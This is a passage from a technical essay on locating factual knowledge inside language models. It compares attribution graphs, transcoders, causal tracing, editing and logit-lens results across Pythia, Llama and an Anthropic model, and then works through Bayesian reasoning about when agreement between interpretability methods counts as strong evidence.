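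Ameisen and colleagues also tested whether influence in the graph predicts effects in the original model. For 20 prompts, they removed each feature in turn and measured how much downstream features changed. The Spearman correlation between influence and measured effect was 0.72, where 1 would be a perfect ranking. That is high enough for the graph to be useful for choosing which features to test. But the comparison ignored whether effects were positive or negative. The researchers also held the MLP outputs fixed in the layer where the feature reads and the next two layers, where direct effects are almost certain to agree with the graph.

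The corrected copy matches the original model less closely as effects pass through more layers. Matching changes to the two models had effects one layer later that pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the normalized squared error was already about 0.4. The mismatch grew considerably over the following layers. The copy predicted the sizes of the effects less accurately than their directions, especially with larger transcoders. This is a problem for factual recall, where the path from an early feature at "Merkel" to "German" at the final token may cross most of the model. The graph can show a possible path, but the researcher has to check that changing the early feature changes the answer.

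Recent work questions whether transcoders are worth training. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced circuits using the model's own MLP neurons and found that about 100 were enough to control whether a verb agrees with its subject. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) argues that many transcoder features are essentially single neurons. It also tested how well Gemma 3 transcoders capture an MLP's response to small input changes. In the late layers, they scored 0.1 to 0.2 lower than a selection of neurons, where 1 is perfect alignment. Ameisen and colleagues had earlier found that neurons did clearly worse than transcoders on the measures they used, so the question is still open. For locating facts, neurons have the definite advantage that each belongs to a single layer of the real model.

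### What the graph leaves out

The method freezes attention, so the graph can show which information moved between tokens but not why it moved. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", a model can predict "Sally" by finding the earlier "Aunt" and copying the word after it. Haiku's graph for this prompt connects the earlier "Sally" to the answer but doesn't show why the model attended to that token.

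An attribution graph can omit the fact itself. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku three options for the year World War II ended. The graph traced the answer "B" to features on the correct option but did not show how the model identified 1945 as correct.

In the Merkel prompt, the words "mother tongue" might affect the answer partly by directing attention to "Merkel". Neither the graph nor the intervention tests would capture this effect, because Ameisen and colleagues freeze attention in both.

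Attention heads also have no nodes of their own in the graph. If a head's matrix turned Merkel into German, the graph would show only a direct edge from a "Merkel" feature to "German", which would hide the lookup. Ameisen and colleagues' graph for Michael Jordan's sport contains direct edges that run only through attention heads. A researcher who looks only at the nodes will tend to credit MLPs with facts that attention may store. In *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*, Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) announced a version of circuit tracing that includes attention.

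By default, the graphs also show only active features. Haiku has "can't answer" features that it suppresses when it recognizes a name, so it may answer a question partly because these features are off. To find them, the researchers had to compare a known name, Michael Jordan, with an unknown one, "Michael Batkin".

### Open models and edited facts

Researchers outside Anthropic can now make these graphs. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) released the *circuit-tracer* library for this purpose, and Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracer* has a public graph of the Dallas prompt for Gemma 2 2B, made with per-layer transcoders. *CLT-Forge* (2026) is a library for training cross-layer transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues estimated that training one with 2 million features for Gemma 2 2B would take about 210 hours on an Nvidia H100 chip, and that training one with 5 million features for the 9-billion-parameter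 version would take over 3,800 hours.

Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath introduced a joint report by researchers from five organizations that had reproduced many of the original findings on small open models. Cross-layer transcoders generally worked better than per-layer ones, though not dramatically. Often there were too many error nodes to trace the important parts of the circuit. The report describes attribution graphs as "execution traces". They can show the steps a model takes from Dallas to Austin on one prompt, but they don't directly show how it stores facts in general.

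In *Circuit-Diff*, Friedman and Song (2026) tried to find the features connected with a fact by editing the fact and comparing the attribution graphs before and after. They used MEMIT on layers 3 to 10 of Gemma 2 2B to change the Eiffel Tower's location from Paris to Rome, and made both graphs with the same cross-layer transcoder. New features appeared at the last subject token in layers 7 to 10 and at the final token in late layers. The features that disappeared were mostly at the final token in layers 15 to 25, with some at the words "in the". Many of the new and lost features had recognizable meanings, such as a lost feature that responded to the Louvre and a new one that responded to Romulus and Remus.

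The new features at the subject token were expected, because MEMIT had written the new fact there. The lost features at the final token show where the model had been preparing to output "Paris". Neither result shows where training had stored the original fact.

The transcoder also approximated the edited model less accurately, because it was trained to reproduce the outputs of the original MLPs. Anything the edit added to a layer's output would therefore first appear in the graph as an error, and only features in later layers could respond to it. On edited facts, the replacement score typically fell by about 0.3.

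A single edit also changed too much of the graph to be informative without filtering. Over 500 edits, 94.4 percent of the nodes in the new graphs counted as newly appeared. Friedman and Song therefore measured how much features changed on prompts about other subjects and kept only nodes that changed more than that, which reduced the share to 14.0 percent. Some of the top features still had nothing to do with the fact. One at the subject token, inside the edited layers, appeared in 12 of 25 edits on unrelated subjects, so it probably responds to MEMIT's changes in general.

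The selection was tested on 24 edits by changing the selected features in the unedited model. Activating the top 5 percent of the new features raised the new answer's logit by 9.98, compared with 5.90 for the same number of features chosen by influence alone. For suppressing the old answer, choosing by influence worked about as well, and with the filter it worked better, lowering the logit by 35.3 compared with 24.8. Comparing the graphs therefore helped find features that promote the inserted fact, but gave little or no advantage in finding those behind the original one.

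## Comparing the results layer by layer: two worked examples

Applying several of these methods to one fact usually gives different layer numbers. Some of the differences are what a correct account would predict, while others are real conflicts. They are easier to tell apart in a table with one row per result, listing the model, the prompts, the token position, the layers, and which of the four location claims the result bears on (storage, subject processing, transfer or readability).

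Comparing layers across models requires a common scale, since layer 16 is halfway up a 32-layer model but near the top of an 18-layer one. If the $L$ layers are numbered from 0, a component in layer $\ell$ spans depths $\ell/L$ to $(\ell+1)/L$, and the vector after that layer is at $(\ell+1)/L$. Layer 17 of GPT-2 XL, for example, spans 35 to 38 percent. These fractions allow only rough comparisons between models. When Hochman and colleagues ran the same lock test on two models, subject processing was sufficient at an average depth of 18 percent in Llama 3.1 8B and 25 percent in Qwen3 8B. A seven-point difference between models is therefore no sign that their results conflict.

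Two rows conflict if they record the same claim about the same facts, model and token position but list clearly different layers. Rows that record different claims should list different layers, in the order that the three-stage account predicts. For example, storage at 15 percent of depth, transfer at 60 percent and readability at 75 percent would fit that account. Transfer at 15 percent and storage at 60 percent would not fit, unless the later weights act at the final token instead of the subject.

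### Which sport an athlete plays

*Fact Finding* (Google DeepMind, 2023) examines in detail how Pythia 2.8B, an open model with 32 layers, recalls which sport an athlete plays. Each prompt contained the example "Fact: Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf", followed by the start of the same sentence about another athlete. The researchers used 1,500 baseball, basketball and American football players for whom the model gave the correct sport a probability above 50 percent. With only three sports, some of these answers may still have been lucky guesses.

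The researchers worked backward from the answer. At the final token, they replaced the output of one MLP or attention head at a time with its output for an athlete in a different sport, and let the change reach only the unembedding. Only a few components had much direct effect on the answer. The most important attention head was head 20 in layer 16, which mostly read from the last token of the athlete's name.

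They then multiplied this head's matrix by the unembedding entries for the three sports, which gave them a classifier that needed no training. It chose the correct sport for 98 percent of the athletes when applied to the vector at the last name token just before layer 16. Accuracy was already about 90 percent by layer 6 and had largely leveled off by layer 8. This is better evidence than an ordinary logit-lens reading at the name, because the classifier decodes the vector the same way as a head the model uses for the task.

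Attention in layers 0 and 1 brings the parts of the name together at its last token, and the lower MLPs then help recall the fact. Disabling either of those layers severely damaged recall, but replacing the outputs of all later attention layers with their averages did little harm. The researchers also removed all the text before the name, which left the later MLPs almost nothing to work with except the name. With both changes, the classifier was still right for 85 percent of athletes after layer 6, and for 94 percent when they included the MLPs up to layer 15.

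This is closer to evidence of storage than most patching results. There is no general rule for working out that Tim Duncan plays basketball, so the components that turn names into sports must contain many of the pairings. Names do give some clues, since Google DeepMind reported that a classifier trained on the combined name tokens alone was right for about 50 percent of athletes, compared with 33 percent by chance. But most of the improvement over that classifier must come from the MLP weights, because almost nothing else in the simplified model could supply it.

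The researchers place the lookup in MLPs 2 to 6, but the upper limit is partly a choice. Accuracy kept rising as they added layers, though more slowly after about layer 5, so they could have stopped almost anywhere between layers 4 and 15. MLPs 8, 11 and 13 also strongly influenced what head 20 read. The researchers think these later MLPs amplify a sport that earlier ones have already looked up, but they did not prove it.

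### What the neurons did not explain

The same team then tried to work out how the five MLPs perform the lookup, but considered this part mostly a failure. The simplest hypothesis was that individual neurons recognize a combination such as "Michael" and "Jordan" and directly add everything the model knows about that person. Each athlete would then activate many neurons, which would each respond to many other athletes as well.

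Several results contradict this. Cutting the connections between the MLPs, especially those from layer 2, damaged performance, so the layers do not simply work side by side. The researchers also disabled the neurons one at a time and measured the effect on nine facts about Michael Jordan. The effects on different facts were almost unrelated, except for two facts whose answers were both years. If the same neurons supplied all nine facts, the effects should have been similar. The model may therefore use the same layers but different neurons for Jordan's sport and his other attributes.

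Another test measured how strongly a neuron responds to the full name beyond its responses to the two parts:

$$N = E(\text{Michael Jordan}) - E(\text{Michael, other surname}) - E(\text{other first name, Jordan}) + E(\text{neither})$$

Here $E$ is the neuron's average activity. $N$ is zero if the neuron just adds its separate responses to "Michael" and "Jordan", and positive if it responds only to the two together. The researchers then estimated that a median of about 23 percent of this extra response reached head 20 directly from the neurons that had produced it. Much of the combining had therefore happened in earlier neurons, whose output later neurons passed on or developed further.

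The alternative hypothesis, "hash and lookup", has two steps. Early MLPs scramble each full name into a pattern unlike that of any other name, and later MLPs match the pattern to a sport. Scrambling would help prevent false matches. If a basketball neuron simply adds up inputs from first names and surnames, and is active for both Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan, it must also be active for at least one of "Michael Duncan" and "Tim Jordan". The MLPs do break up this additive structure more than MLPs with randomly shuffled weights. But a trained classifier could detect the sport increasingly well across the layers that were supposed to only scramble names, which rules out a clean division between the steps. A mixture of scrambling and lookup remains possible, but the researchers found it very hard to test.

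They did find one informative neuron, number 6045 in layer 5. It was more active for a random baseball player than for a random athlete in another sport about 89 percent of the time. Fixing it at its average value raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer, so this is equivalent to that probability falling from about 85 to 75 percent. But the neuron partly amplifies information that earlier layers have already added, and it also responds to unrelated text, including the word "External" in "External Links". The evidence supports an entry for MLPs 2 to 6 as a group, but not one that assigns baseball to this neuron or any athlete's sport to a single layer.

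### Adding up clues from the name and the question

*Fact Finding* focused mainly on how the model distinguishes one sport from another. *Summing Up the Facts*, which also used Pythia 2.8B, studied what makes the model name a sport at all. Its small dataset had 106 prompts covering ten relations, with only 15 athletes for the prompt "plays the sport of".

Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda calculated how much each component added directly to each answer's logit by multiplying its output at the final token by the unembedding. They also divided each head's contribution according to the tokens it had read from. Subject heads got more than ten times as much of their contribution to the correct answer from the subject as from the relation. The ratio was reversed for relation heads, and mixed heads drew on both. The MLPs at the final token also raised the logits of many sports, largely regardless of the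 athlete. Over the whole dataset, subject heads supplied 18 percent of the correct answer's logit, relation heads 24 percent, mixed heads 27 percent and MLPs 30 percent. These figures leave out several components that lowered the correct answer's logit.

Head 15 in layer 22, a mixed head, shows how such contributions can combine. On the Michael Jordan prompt, neither of its two sources clearly favored "basketball" by itself. The information it read from his name added 0.397 to the logit for "basketball" and 0.354 to the logit for "football". The information it read from "plays the sport of" added 1.026 for "basketball" and 1.082 for "games". In the combined output, "basketball" came first with 1.427, ahead of "games" with 1.354.

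The importance of each part depends heavily on the measure. The researchers removed the direct contribution of each group in turn and recorded the increase in loss on the sports prompts:

| Contribution removed | Increase in loss |
|---|---|
| Subject heads | 17% |
| Relation heads | 254% |
| Mixed heads | 346% |
| MLPs at the final token | 483% |

The subject heads seem to matter little when their effect is measured by loss. Loss depends on the correct word's probability relative to the whole vocabulary, so it rises sharply when the model loses its general preference for sports. *Fact Finding* measured the difference between two sports, so anything that promotes both equally cancels out. The two studies can therefore rank the same components differently without disagreeing, and the table needs to note the measure used.

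Subject heads also extract information that is irrelevant to the prompt. One still promotes "basketball" when the prompt is about which country Michael Jordan is from. This supports the idea that the model looks up the sport regardless of the question. *Fact Finding* also supports this idea, since its classifier could still identify the sport fairly accurately when the model was given only the athlete's name.

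The position column can change with model size. In Pythia 6.9B, one head promoted "basketball" for Jordan and "soccer" for David Beckham while reading only from the relation tokens. When the researchers stopped those tokens from attending to the name, the head promoted the same sports for every player. Information about the athlete had evidently reached the relation tokens first, so searching only the connections between the name and the final token would have missed part of the path.

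### The Michael Jordan graph

Anthropic researchers studied the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" in 18-layer models. In the earlier work, part of *Circuits Updates* (2024), they applied a sparse autoencoder, a trained network that breaks a vector into a small number of active features, at layer 9. They then estimated how much each feature at "Jordan" favored "basketball" over "golf". The top feature responded to basketball terms such as "layup" and "point guard". Information about the sport was therefore present at "Jordan" by layer 9, but it could have appeared much earlier, because they examined only that layer.

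They then calculated from the weights which attention heads would turn this feature into a higher score for "basketball". The top five were in layers 11, 13 and 14, and the same heads did the equivalent for baseball and tennis. This calculation shows what the heads would write if they read from "Jordan", but not how much they attend to it.

The researchers also replaced athletes' surnames with "Smith". "Serena" alone seemed to be enough for the model to predict tennis, but it appeared to need the full names of Michael Jordan and Babe Ruth to predict their sports. So even within this relation, some answers may depend on recognizing a person and others on a single distinctive word. Anthropic described the work as preliminary.

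Ameisen and colleagues later made an attribution graph for the same prompt, which their 18-layer model completed with "basketball" at 65 percent probability. The graph had two main routes. In the first, "plays" and "sport" activated features that promote naming a sport, and these raised the scores of basketball, football and other sports. In the second, features for Michael Jordan and other celebrities activated features for discussions of basketball, and these raised the score of "basketball" and lowered the score of "football".

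The researchers tested the graph by suppressing groups of features in the original model. Suppressing the basketball features had a large effect on the answer. Suppressing either the "sport" group or the "Michael Jordan" group greatly reduced the score of "basketball" but had a smaller effect on the other group. If the model had used a single chain from the name through the word "sport" to the answer, suppressing the first link should have strongly affected the next. The results therefore support two largely parallel routes, although the experiment covered only one prompt.

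These are the main results in the form described above:

| Result | Model | Prompts | Position | Depth | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLPs 2–6 turn a name into a sport | Pythia 2.8B | 1,500 athletes | Last name token | 6–22% | Storage (as a group) and subject processing |
| Heads in layers 16–22 extract the sport | Pythia 2.8B | 1,500 athletes, and a separate set of 15 | Final token | 50–72% | Transfer |
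| A basketball feature is active | 18-layer model | Michael Jordan | Last name token | 50–56% at the latest | Subject processing |
| Heads in layers 11–14 can promote the sport | 18-layer model | Three athletes | Final token (assumed) | 61–83% | Transfer |
| Name and question contribute by separate routes | 18-layer model | Michael Jordan | Several | No single range | Transfer |

As predicted, the sport is available at the athlete's name in an earlier layer than the heads that extract it, in both Pythia and the 18-layer models. The basketball feature's position at about half of the depth only sets an upper limit on where the lookup happens, so it does not contradict the much earlier lookup in Pythia. In both *Summing Up the Facts* and the attribution graph, the question contributes separately from the name, although the models and methods differ.

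*Fact Finding* and *Summing Up the Facts* both identify head 20 in layer 16 and head 9 in layer 21 as extracting the sport, but this agreement is less impressive because they examined the same model with similar prompts, and Nanda worked on both. It helps confirm that these heads extract the sport, but doesn't show that other models work the same way.

One head can also belong in more than one row. In *Fact Finding*, head 20 in layer 16 reads the sport at the last name token and writes it back there, and the next five most important heads rely heavily on this output. Useful computation therefore continues at the name long after the sport has become detectable. Testing only whether the model still answers correctly without this computation might miss its contribution.

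None of the studies identifies the weights that pair Michael Jordan with basketball. *Fact Finding* comes closest, but it only narrows the search to five layers containing roughly 50,000 neurons. Nor do the studies fully explain why the heads attend to the name. *Fact Finding* suggests that the MLP in layer 1 helps the heads detect that the person is an athlete, even though it contributes little to identifying the sport. The attribution graph would miss this role because its attention patterns are frozen. It is also unclear how much of this applies to Angela Merkel's mother tongue, since nearly all of the layer-by-layer evidence here concerns a few popular sports.

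### An apparent conflict in Llama 3.1 8B

The second example compares two results for the same model that seem much harder to reconcile:

| Result | Prompts | Position | Average layer | Depth | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locking the name's vectors preserves the answer | 2,000 CounterFact prompts, all answered correctly | Subject's name | 4.61 of 32 | 18% | Subject processing |
| The answer's first token enters the logit lens's top ten | 817 TruthfulQA questions, answered correctly or not | Final token | 29.4 of 32 | 92% | Readability |

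The first result comes from Hochman and colleagues and the second from Gao. A reader could take them to mean that the model retrieves facts near the bottom or near the top. Hochman and colleagues number the layers from 0 and Gao numbers them from 1, so on Gao's numbering the averages are 5.6 and 29.4, about 24 layers apart.

Part of this gap comes from Gao's rule of assigning layer 32 to answers that never entered the top ten at an intermediate layer, which were 71 percent of all answers. For the overall average to be 29.4, the layers at which the remaining answers first appeared must have averaged about 23. Leaving out the 71 percent therefore shrinks the gap from 24 layers to about 17. But layer 23 can't be taken as the true average, because some of the omitted answers may have become readable late. Others were probably absent altogether, since Llama chose the correct answer in only 19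 percent of the multiple-choice questions.

Much of the remaining gap could be the delay between processing the name, which is what locking tests, and delivering the answer to the final token, where Gao applied the lens. In Pythia 2.8B, which also has 32 layers, the sport was mostly available at the name after the seventh layer, but the main heads that extracted it were in the seventeenth to twenty-third, a delay of 10 to 16 layers without any conflict. Llama may differ from Pythia, but this delay makes a gap of 17 layers unsurprising.

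Hochman and colleagues also found direct evidence of a delay in Llama. After the name had been processed sufficiently, later layers almost always still had to read from it. Their test doesn't show how many layers later this happened, and inserting another person's vectors may have made the damage look worse by supplying a competing answer.

The remaining differences are harder to quantify. On TruthfulQA, the lens may be tracking only the first word of an answer, while the CounterFact answers are single tokens. The thresholds also differ. Locking requires the correct answer to stay in first place, but the lens test only requires it to be in the top ten. This difference can greatly affect the results. When Gao required first place in Qwen2.5-7B, all 817 answers counted as appearing only at the final layer. Word order may also matter. Most of the prompts used by Hochman and colleagues put the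 relation before the name, and in the few that reversed the order, Llama's paths ended in later layers.

The published averages therefore do not establish a conflict, but they cannot rule one out, because the studies share no prompts. TruthfulQA is unsuitable for a direct comparison because questions like the one about eating watermelon seeds have no named subject to lock. CounterFact would work for both methods.

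### One experiment on shared prompts

To settle the matter, a researcher could take CounterFact prompts that Llama answers correctly with a single token, remove those it could answer by guessing, and make three measurements on each:

1. Lock the name's vectors after each layer in turn, and record the earliest layer at which the model still gives the correct answer. Call this $S$, for subject processing.
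2. Block attention from all later tokens to the name in every layer above a chosen one. Record the lowest such layer at which the answer survives, and call it $T$, for transfer. Blocking is preferable here to inserting another person's vectors, because it does not add a competing answer.
3. Apply the logit lens at the final token in an ordinary run. Record the earliest layer from which the correct answer stays in first place, and call it $R$, for readability.

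The three numbers should be compared within each prompt before any averaging. Otherwise, a group of easy facts with early processing and a group of hard facts with late readability could create a gap that no single fact has. The layers below are invented, and all count from 1:

| $S$ | $T$ | $R$ | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 20 | 22 | The model processes the name early, and the answer becomes readable soon after attention delivers it. |
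| 6 | 12 | 29 | The final token has what it needs by layer 12, but later layers still have to turn it into a readable answer. |
| 6 | 28 | 29 | The name is ready early, but attention does not finish delivering the information until near the top. |
| 18 | 20 | 10 | The answer is readable before the model has finished with the name, so the prompt may suggest the answer or the account may be wrong. |

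The first three patterns are all compatible with the subject being processed early and the answer becoming readable late. They differ in what happens in between, which neither existing study measured. To distinguish the second pattern from a slow build-up at the name, the researcher could repeat the lens reading while holding the vectors for "Angela Merkel" fixed after layer 6. If "German" still rises to first place at layer 29, the delay cannot come from further processing of the name.

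## When agreement between methods is strong evidence

Causal tracing, an editing test and an attribution graph might all indicate that GPT-2 XL stores Merkel's mother tongue in the MLPs of layers 13 to 22. They might agree because the claim is true, or because they share a weakness that would lead to those layers even if the claim were false. The less likely the agreement would be if the claim were false, the more it should raise a researcher's confidence.

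### Multiplying likelihood ratios

Write $H$ for the location claim and $E_1$ for the result of the first method. The likelihood ratio, $P(E_1 \mid H)/P(E_1 \mid \neg H)$, is how much more probable the result is if the claim is true than if it is false. By Bayes' theorem, the researcher multiplies the odds of the claim by this ratio. For several results, the rules of probability give

$$\frac{P(E_1,\dots,E_n \mid H)}{P(E_1,\dots,E_n \mid \neg H)} = \prod_{i=1}^{n}\frac{P(E_i \mid H, E_1,\dots,E_{i-1})}{P(E_i \mid \neg H, E_1,\dots,E_{i-1})}$$

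Each factor on the right is the ratio for one result given the earlier ones. It reduces to $P(E_i \mid H)/P(E_i \mid \neg H)$ if the earlier results don't change the probability of $E_i$, both when the claim is true and when it is false.

When agreement between methods is weak evidence for a claim, it is mostly because the methods would tend to agree even if the claim were false. Schupbach (2018), in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*, illustrates this with the jittering motion that Robert Brown saw in pollen grains in 1827, which physicists later explained by the movement of molecules in the water. Suppose that explanation is false and something alive in the pollen causes the motion. Seeing the motion in one kind of pollen then makes it more probable in the next kind, so the second observation adds less evidence for the molecular explanation than the first. Similarly, if a model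 predicts "German" from the sound of "Merkel" rather than from a stored fact, and causal tracing has identified the layers that make this prediction, an attribution graph will probably identify them too.

### The effect of a shared flaw

In this example, each method points to layers 13 to 22 with probability 0.8 if the claim is true and 0.2 if it is false. (These numbers are invented, but 0.2 is about the chance that a layer picked at random from the 48 falls in that range.) One such result has a likelihood ratio of 4, and three independent ones have a ratio of $4^3 = 64$. If the researcher gave the claim a 10 percent chance beforehand, the three results would raise it to 88 percent.

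Now add a 5 percent chance that the methods share a flaw that makes every one of them point to these layers, whether or not the claim is true. The probability of three positive results is then

$$\text{if true: } 0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.8^3 = 0.5364, \qquad \text{if false: } 0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.2^3 = 0.0576$$

The ratio falls from 64 to 9.3, and the claim's chance rises from 10 percent to only 51 percent. Adding more methods with the same flaw soon makes things worse:

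| Positive results, all methods agreeing | Ratio without a shared flaw | Ratio with a 5% chance of one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3.4 |
| 2 | 16 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 64 | 9.3 |
| 4 | 256 | 8.5 |
| 5 | 1,024 | 7.2 |
| 10 | 1,048,576 | 3.0 |

Suppose each method is right 80 percent of the time and errs independently, except for a 5 percent chance that a shared flaw makes every method support the claim whether or not it is true. Without the flaw, three methods would all support a false claim only 0.8 percent of the time, so if they do all support one, there is an 87 percent chance that the flaw is responsible. Adding methods cannot reduce the probability of unanimous support for a false claim below 5 percent, but it keeps reducing the probability of unanimous support for a true one. Without the flaw, ten methods would all support a true claim only 11 percent of the time. After three positive results,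 a fourth is more probable if the claim is false (89 percent) than if it is true (82 percent), so it counts slightly against the claim.

More accurate methods would help, but with a 5 percent chance of a flaw, the ratio could never exceed $1/0.05 = 20$. The ratio also depends heavily on that chance. With three methods, the ratio is 29 if the chance is 1 percent and 3 if it is 20 percent. The best remedy is to add a method without the flaw. If the fourth method were equally accurate but did not have the flaw, a positive result from it would raise the ratio from 9.3 to 37.

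Philosophers of science call a result robust if different methods agree on it. In *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, Wimsatt (1981) explained the appeal of using several methods. If each of $m$ independent ways of reaching a result fails with probability $p_0$, the probability that they all fail is $p_0^m$. He also warned of "illusory robustness", where the methods only seem independent.

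Wimsatt's main example is group selection, the idea that natural selection can act on groups as well as individuals. The biologist Michael Wade reviewed twelve mathematical models of it, and almost all of them predicted that it would rarely matter. But in Wade's own experiments with flour beetles, group selection was strong enough to overwhelm opposing individual selection. Wade then found five unrealistic assumptions in the models, each of which made group selection look weaker. Every model made at least three of them, and five models made all five. Both supporters and skeptics of group selection had built the models, so their different views had not prevented the problem. Similarly, several research groups that all test GPT-2 XL on CounterFact may repeat one another's mistakes.

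### Repeating a method or adding another

A second method seems obviously better than a second run of the first one. Bovens and Hartmann (2002), in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, showed that this is not always so. In their model, an instrument has probability $r$ of being perfectly reliable. Otherwise it is useless and gives a positive result with probability $a$, whatever the truth. When both results concern the same prediction, two instruments provide more support than one instrument used twice only if

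$$2(1-a)(1-r) < 1$$

In one of their examples, $r$ and $a$ are both 0.2, and the hypothesis starts with a probability of 50 percent. Two positive results from the same instrument raise it to 80 percent, but two from different instruments raise it to only 77 percent. A useless instrument would rarely give two positive results, so getting two from the same instrument is evidence that it works.

This exception is unlikely to help much with locating facts, because some of the methods give positive results too easily. If a useless method gives positive results 90 percent of the time, the left side of the inequality is at most 0.2, and a different method is always better.

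A second positive result from the same method, on a different prediction, can lower confidence in the claim. Suppose the method has only a 20 percent chance of being reliable. A researcher uses it to test two predictions, each with a 40 percent chance of being true if the location claim is right and a 10 percent chance if it is wrong. Starting from 50 percent, the first positive result raises the claim's probability to 51.9 percent, and the second lowers it to 51.1 percent. The probability falls because two positive results for such unlikely predictions suggest that the method gives positive results whether or not the predictions are true.

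Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, objected that an unreliable source may be systematically biased rather than random. Modeling unreliable sources this way restores the advantage of varied evidence, although the result is more complicated when sources are only partly independent. Unreliable methods for locating facts are probably biased rather than random. For example, the middle-layer peak in GPT-2 XL was much higher when Zhang and Nanda corrupted the subject with noise than when they replaced it. If noise exaggerates the peak, using noise on more prompts will repeat the exaggeration.

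### Ruling out a rival explanation

Brown's experiments were similar, but together they were persuasive. He found the motion in other kinds of pollen, which ruled out the unusual shape of the first kind as the cause. He also found it in powdered minerals, which ruled out a vital force in living matter. Schupbach concludes that varied evidence doesn't have to be independent. A new test adds support if the claim strongly predicts one result and a remaining rival explanation strongly predicts the opposite, even if the test is otherwise nearly the same as the last one.

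The amount of support depends on how plausible the rival was. Let $h$ be the current probability of the claim and $c$ the probability of everything other than the claim and the rival. If the result is nearly certain under the claim, nearly impossible under the rival, and has probability $k$ under everything else, then Schupbach's analysis gives

$$P(H \mid \text{new result}) \approx \frac{h}{h + ck}$$

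Suppose $k$ is 1 and the claim has a probability of 40 percent, the rival 50 percent and everything else 10 percent. Ruling out the rival raises the claim to 80 percent. If the rival had only 5 percent and everything else 55 percent, ruling it out would raise the claim to just 42 percent. The next experiment should therefore be one that could rule out the most plausible rival, which may not be the experiment with the most unusual method.

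One plausible rival to the claim that layers 13 to 22 store Merkel's mother tongue is that these layers are a convenient place to edit any fact. Both could be true, but Schupbach's account also covers rivals that are compatible with the claim. Anyone who accepts this rival can already explain a successful edit, so the edit no longer supports the storage claim. Repeating the edits on facts that causal tracing assigns to other layers could rule out the rival without a new method, and the original edit would then regain some of its value as evidence.

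A researcher can rule out only the rival explanations that someone has thought of. Wade, for example, examined the assumptions behind the group-selection models only after an experiment had contradicted their results. Using a very different kind of method gives some protection against explanations that nobody has thought of.

### Agreement about one fact or about every fact

Two methods could agree on layers 13 to 22 for Merkel's mother tongue because they give those layers for nearly every fact. Psychological tests have a similar problem, since a score depends partly on the trait it is meant to measure and partly on the method. In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Campbell and Fiske (1959) therefore asked for two kinds of evidence. Different methods of measuring the same trait should agree (convergent validity), and measures of different traits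 should not agree too closely (discriminant validity). Checking both requires at least two traits and two methods.

One of their examples comes from experiments on drives in animals. Hunger and thirst, both measured with an activity wheel, had a correlation of 0.87, about as high as the correlation of each measure with a repeat of itself (0.83 for hunger and 0.92 for thirst). But hunger measured with the wheel had a correlation of only 0.48 with hunger measured by a different apparatus, so the wheel scores evidently depended heavily on the apparatus.

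To apply this to location claims, treat each fact as a trait. A method's scores for all 48 layers on one fact form a layer profile, and the researcher can calculate the correlation between any two profiles. The numbers here are invented:

| Profiles compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Same fact, same method, different wordings | 0.95 |
| Different facts, same method | 0.85 |
| Same fact, different methods | 0.60 |
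| Different facts, different methods | 0.58 |

The two methods correlate at 0.60 when applied to the same fact and at 0.58 when one is applied to the wrong fact, so nearly all of their agreement is about the model in general. Campbell and Fiske required the 0.60 to be well above zero, higher than the 0.58, and preferably higher than the 0.85 as well. They also wanted the traits to be related in the same way whichever method measured them. Published psychological tests often failed even the second requirement.

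The average results of causal tracing and editing in GPT-2 XL both peak at layer 17, which is a form of convergence. But when Hase and colleagues looked at individual facts in GPT-J, a fact's tracing effect barely predicted where editing it would work best. This resembles a lack of discriminant validity.

The comparison is still useful when the methods are not fully independent. Campbell and Fiske point out that a shared source of error raises both correlations between different methods, so the difference between them remains informative. This holds only for errors that affect all facts alike. If the model can infer Merkel's language from her name, the methods could converge on her profile for that reason alone.

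*Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, a recent extension of the framework, applies the same comparisons to underlying variables, each of which researchers estimate from several indicators. For a fact, the indicators could be several wordings of the same question.

### Results that disagree

Agreement between methods may also be less common than these discussions suggest. In *Robustness, Discordance, and Relevance*, Stegenga (2009) argues that different kinds of evidence usually conflict, and that robustness is "worse than useless" as a guide when they do. For example, clinical experience supported the view that influenza spreads through close contact, while mathematical models and some experiments indicated that it could travel through the air. Results may also come in forms that are hard to compare, and Stegenga sees no systematic way to combine them.

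Mechanistic interpretability has the same problem. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026) describes two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about the same mechanism in a neural network. A third study found that both were partly correct but could not be compared because their experimental methods differed.

*Robust and Discordant Evidence*, a reply to Stegenga, defends robustness as an aim of research. The apparent conflict in Llama 3.1 8B between early subject processing and late readability supports this view. Neither result settles where the knowledge is located, but trying to reconcile them shows the need to measure when attention transfers the information.

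Disagreement between methods can also expose an artifact. Stegenga cites a historical study in which several ways of preparing bacteria for electron microscopes all seemed to show a structure, the mesosome, that biologists now consider an artifact. Schupbach describes the same case as a success for varied methods, because biologists recognized the artifact when other preparations failed to show it.

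Researchers can use likelihood ratios to combine conflicting results if they know how often each method errs. In the example with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, a negative result has a ratio of $0.2/0.8 = 1/4$, so two positive results and one negative give a ratio of 4 if the methods share no flaw. Researchers therefore have to report every method they tried. If someone uses five methods, gets three positive results and two negative, and publishes only the positive ones, readers will calculate a ratio of 64 when the correct figure is 4.

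One negative result can strengthen the case by making a shared flaw less likely. With the 5 percent chance of a flaw that affects every method, ten positive results out of ten give a ratio of 3.0. Nine out of ten give a ratio of $4^8 = 65{,}536$, because one negative result rules out the flaw. Real flaws rarely affect every method with certainty, so nobody should take that number literally, but a researcher should be suspicious if imperfect methods never disagree.

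### What the methods share

To estimate the chance of a shared flaw, a researcher has to know what the methods have in common. The main candidates for the Merkel prompt are these:

| Shared element | Where it matters | False agreement it could cause | Change that would remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
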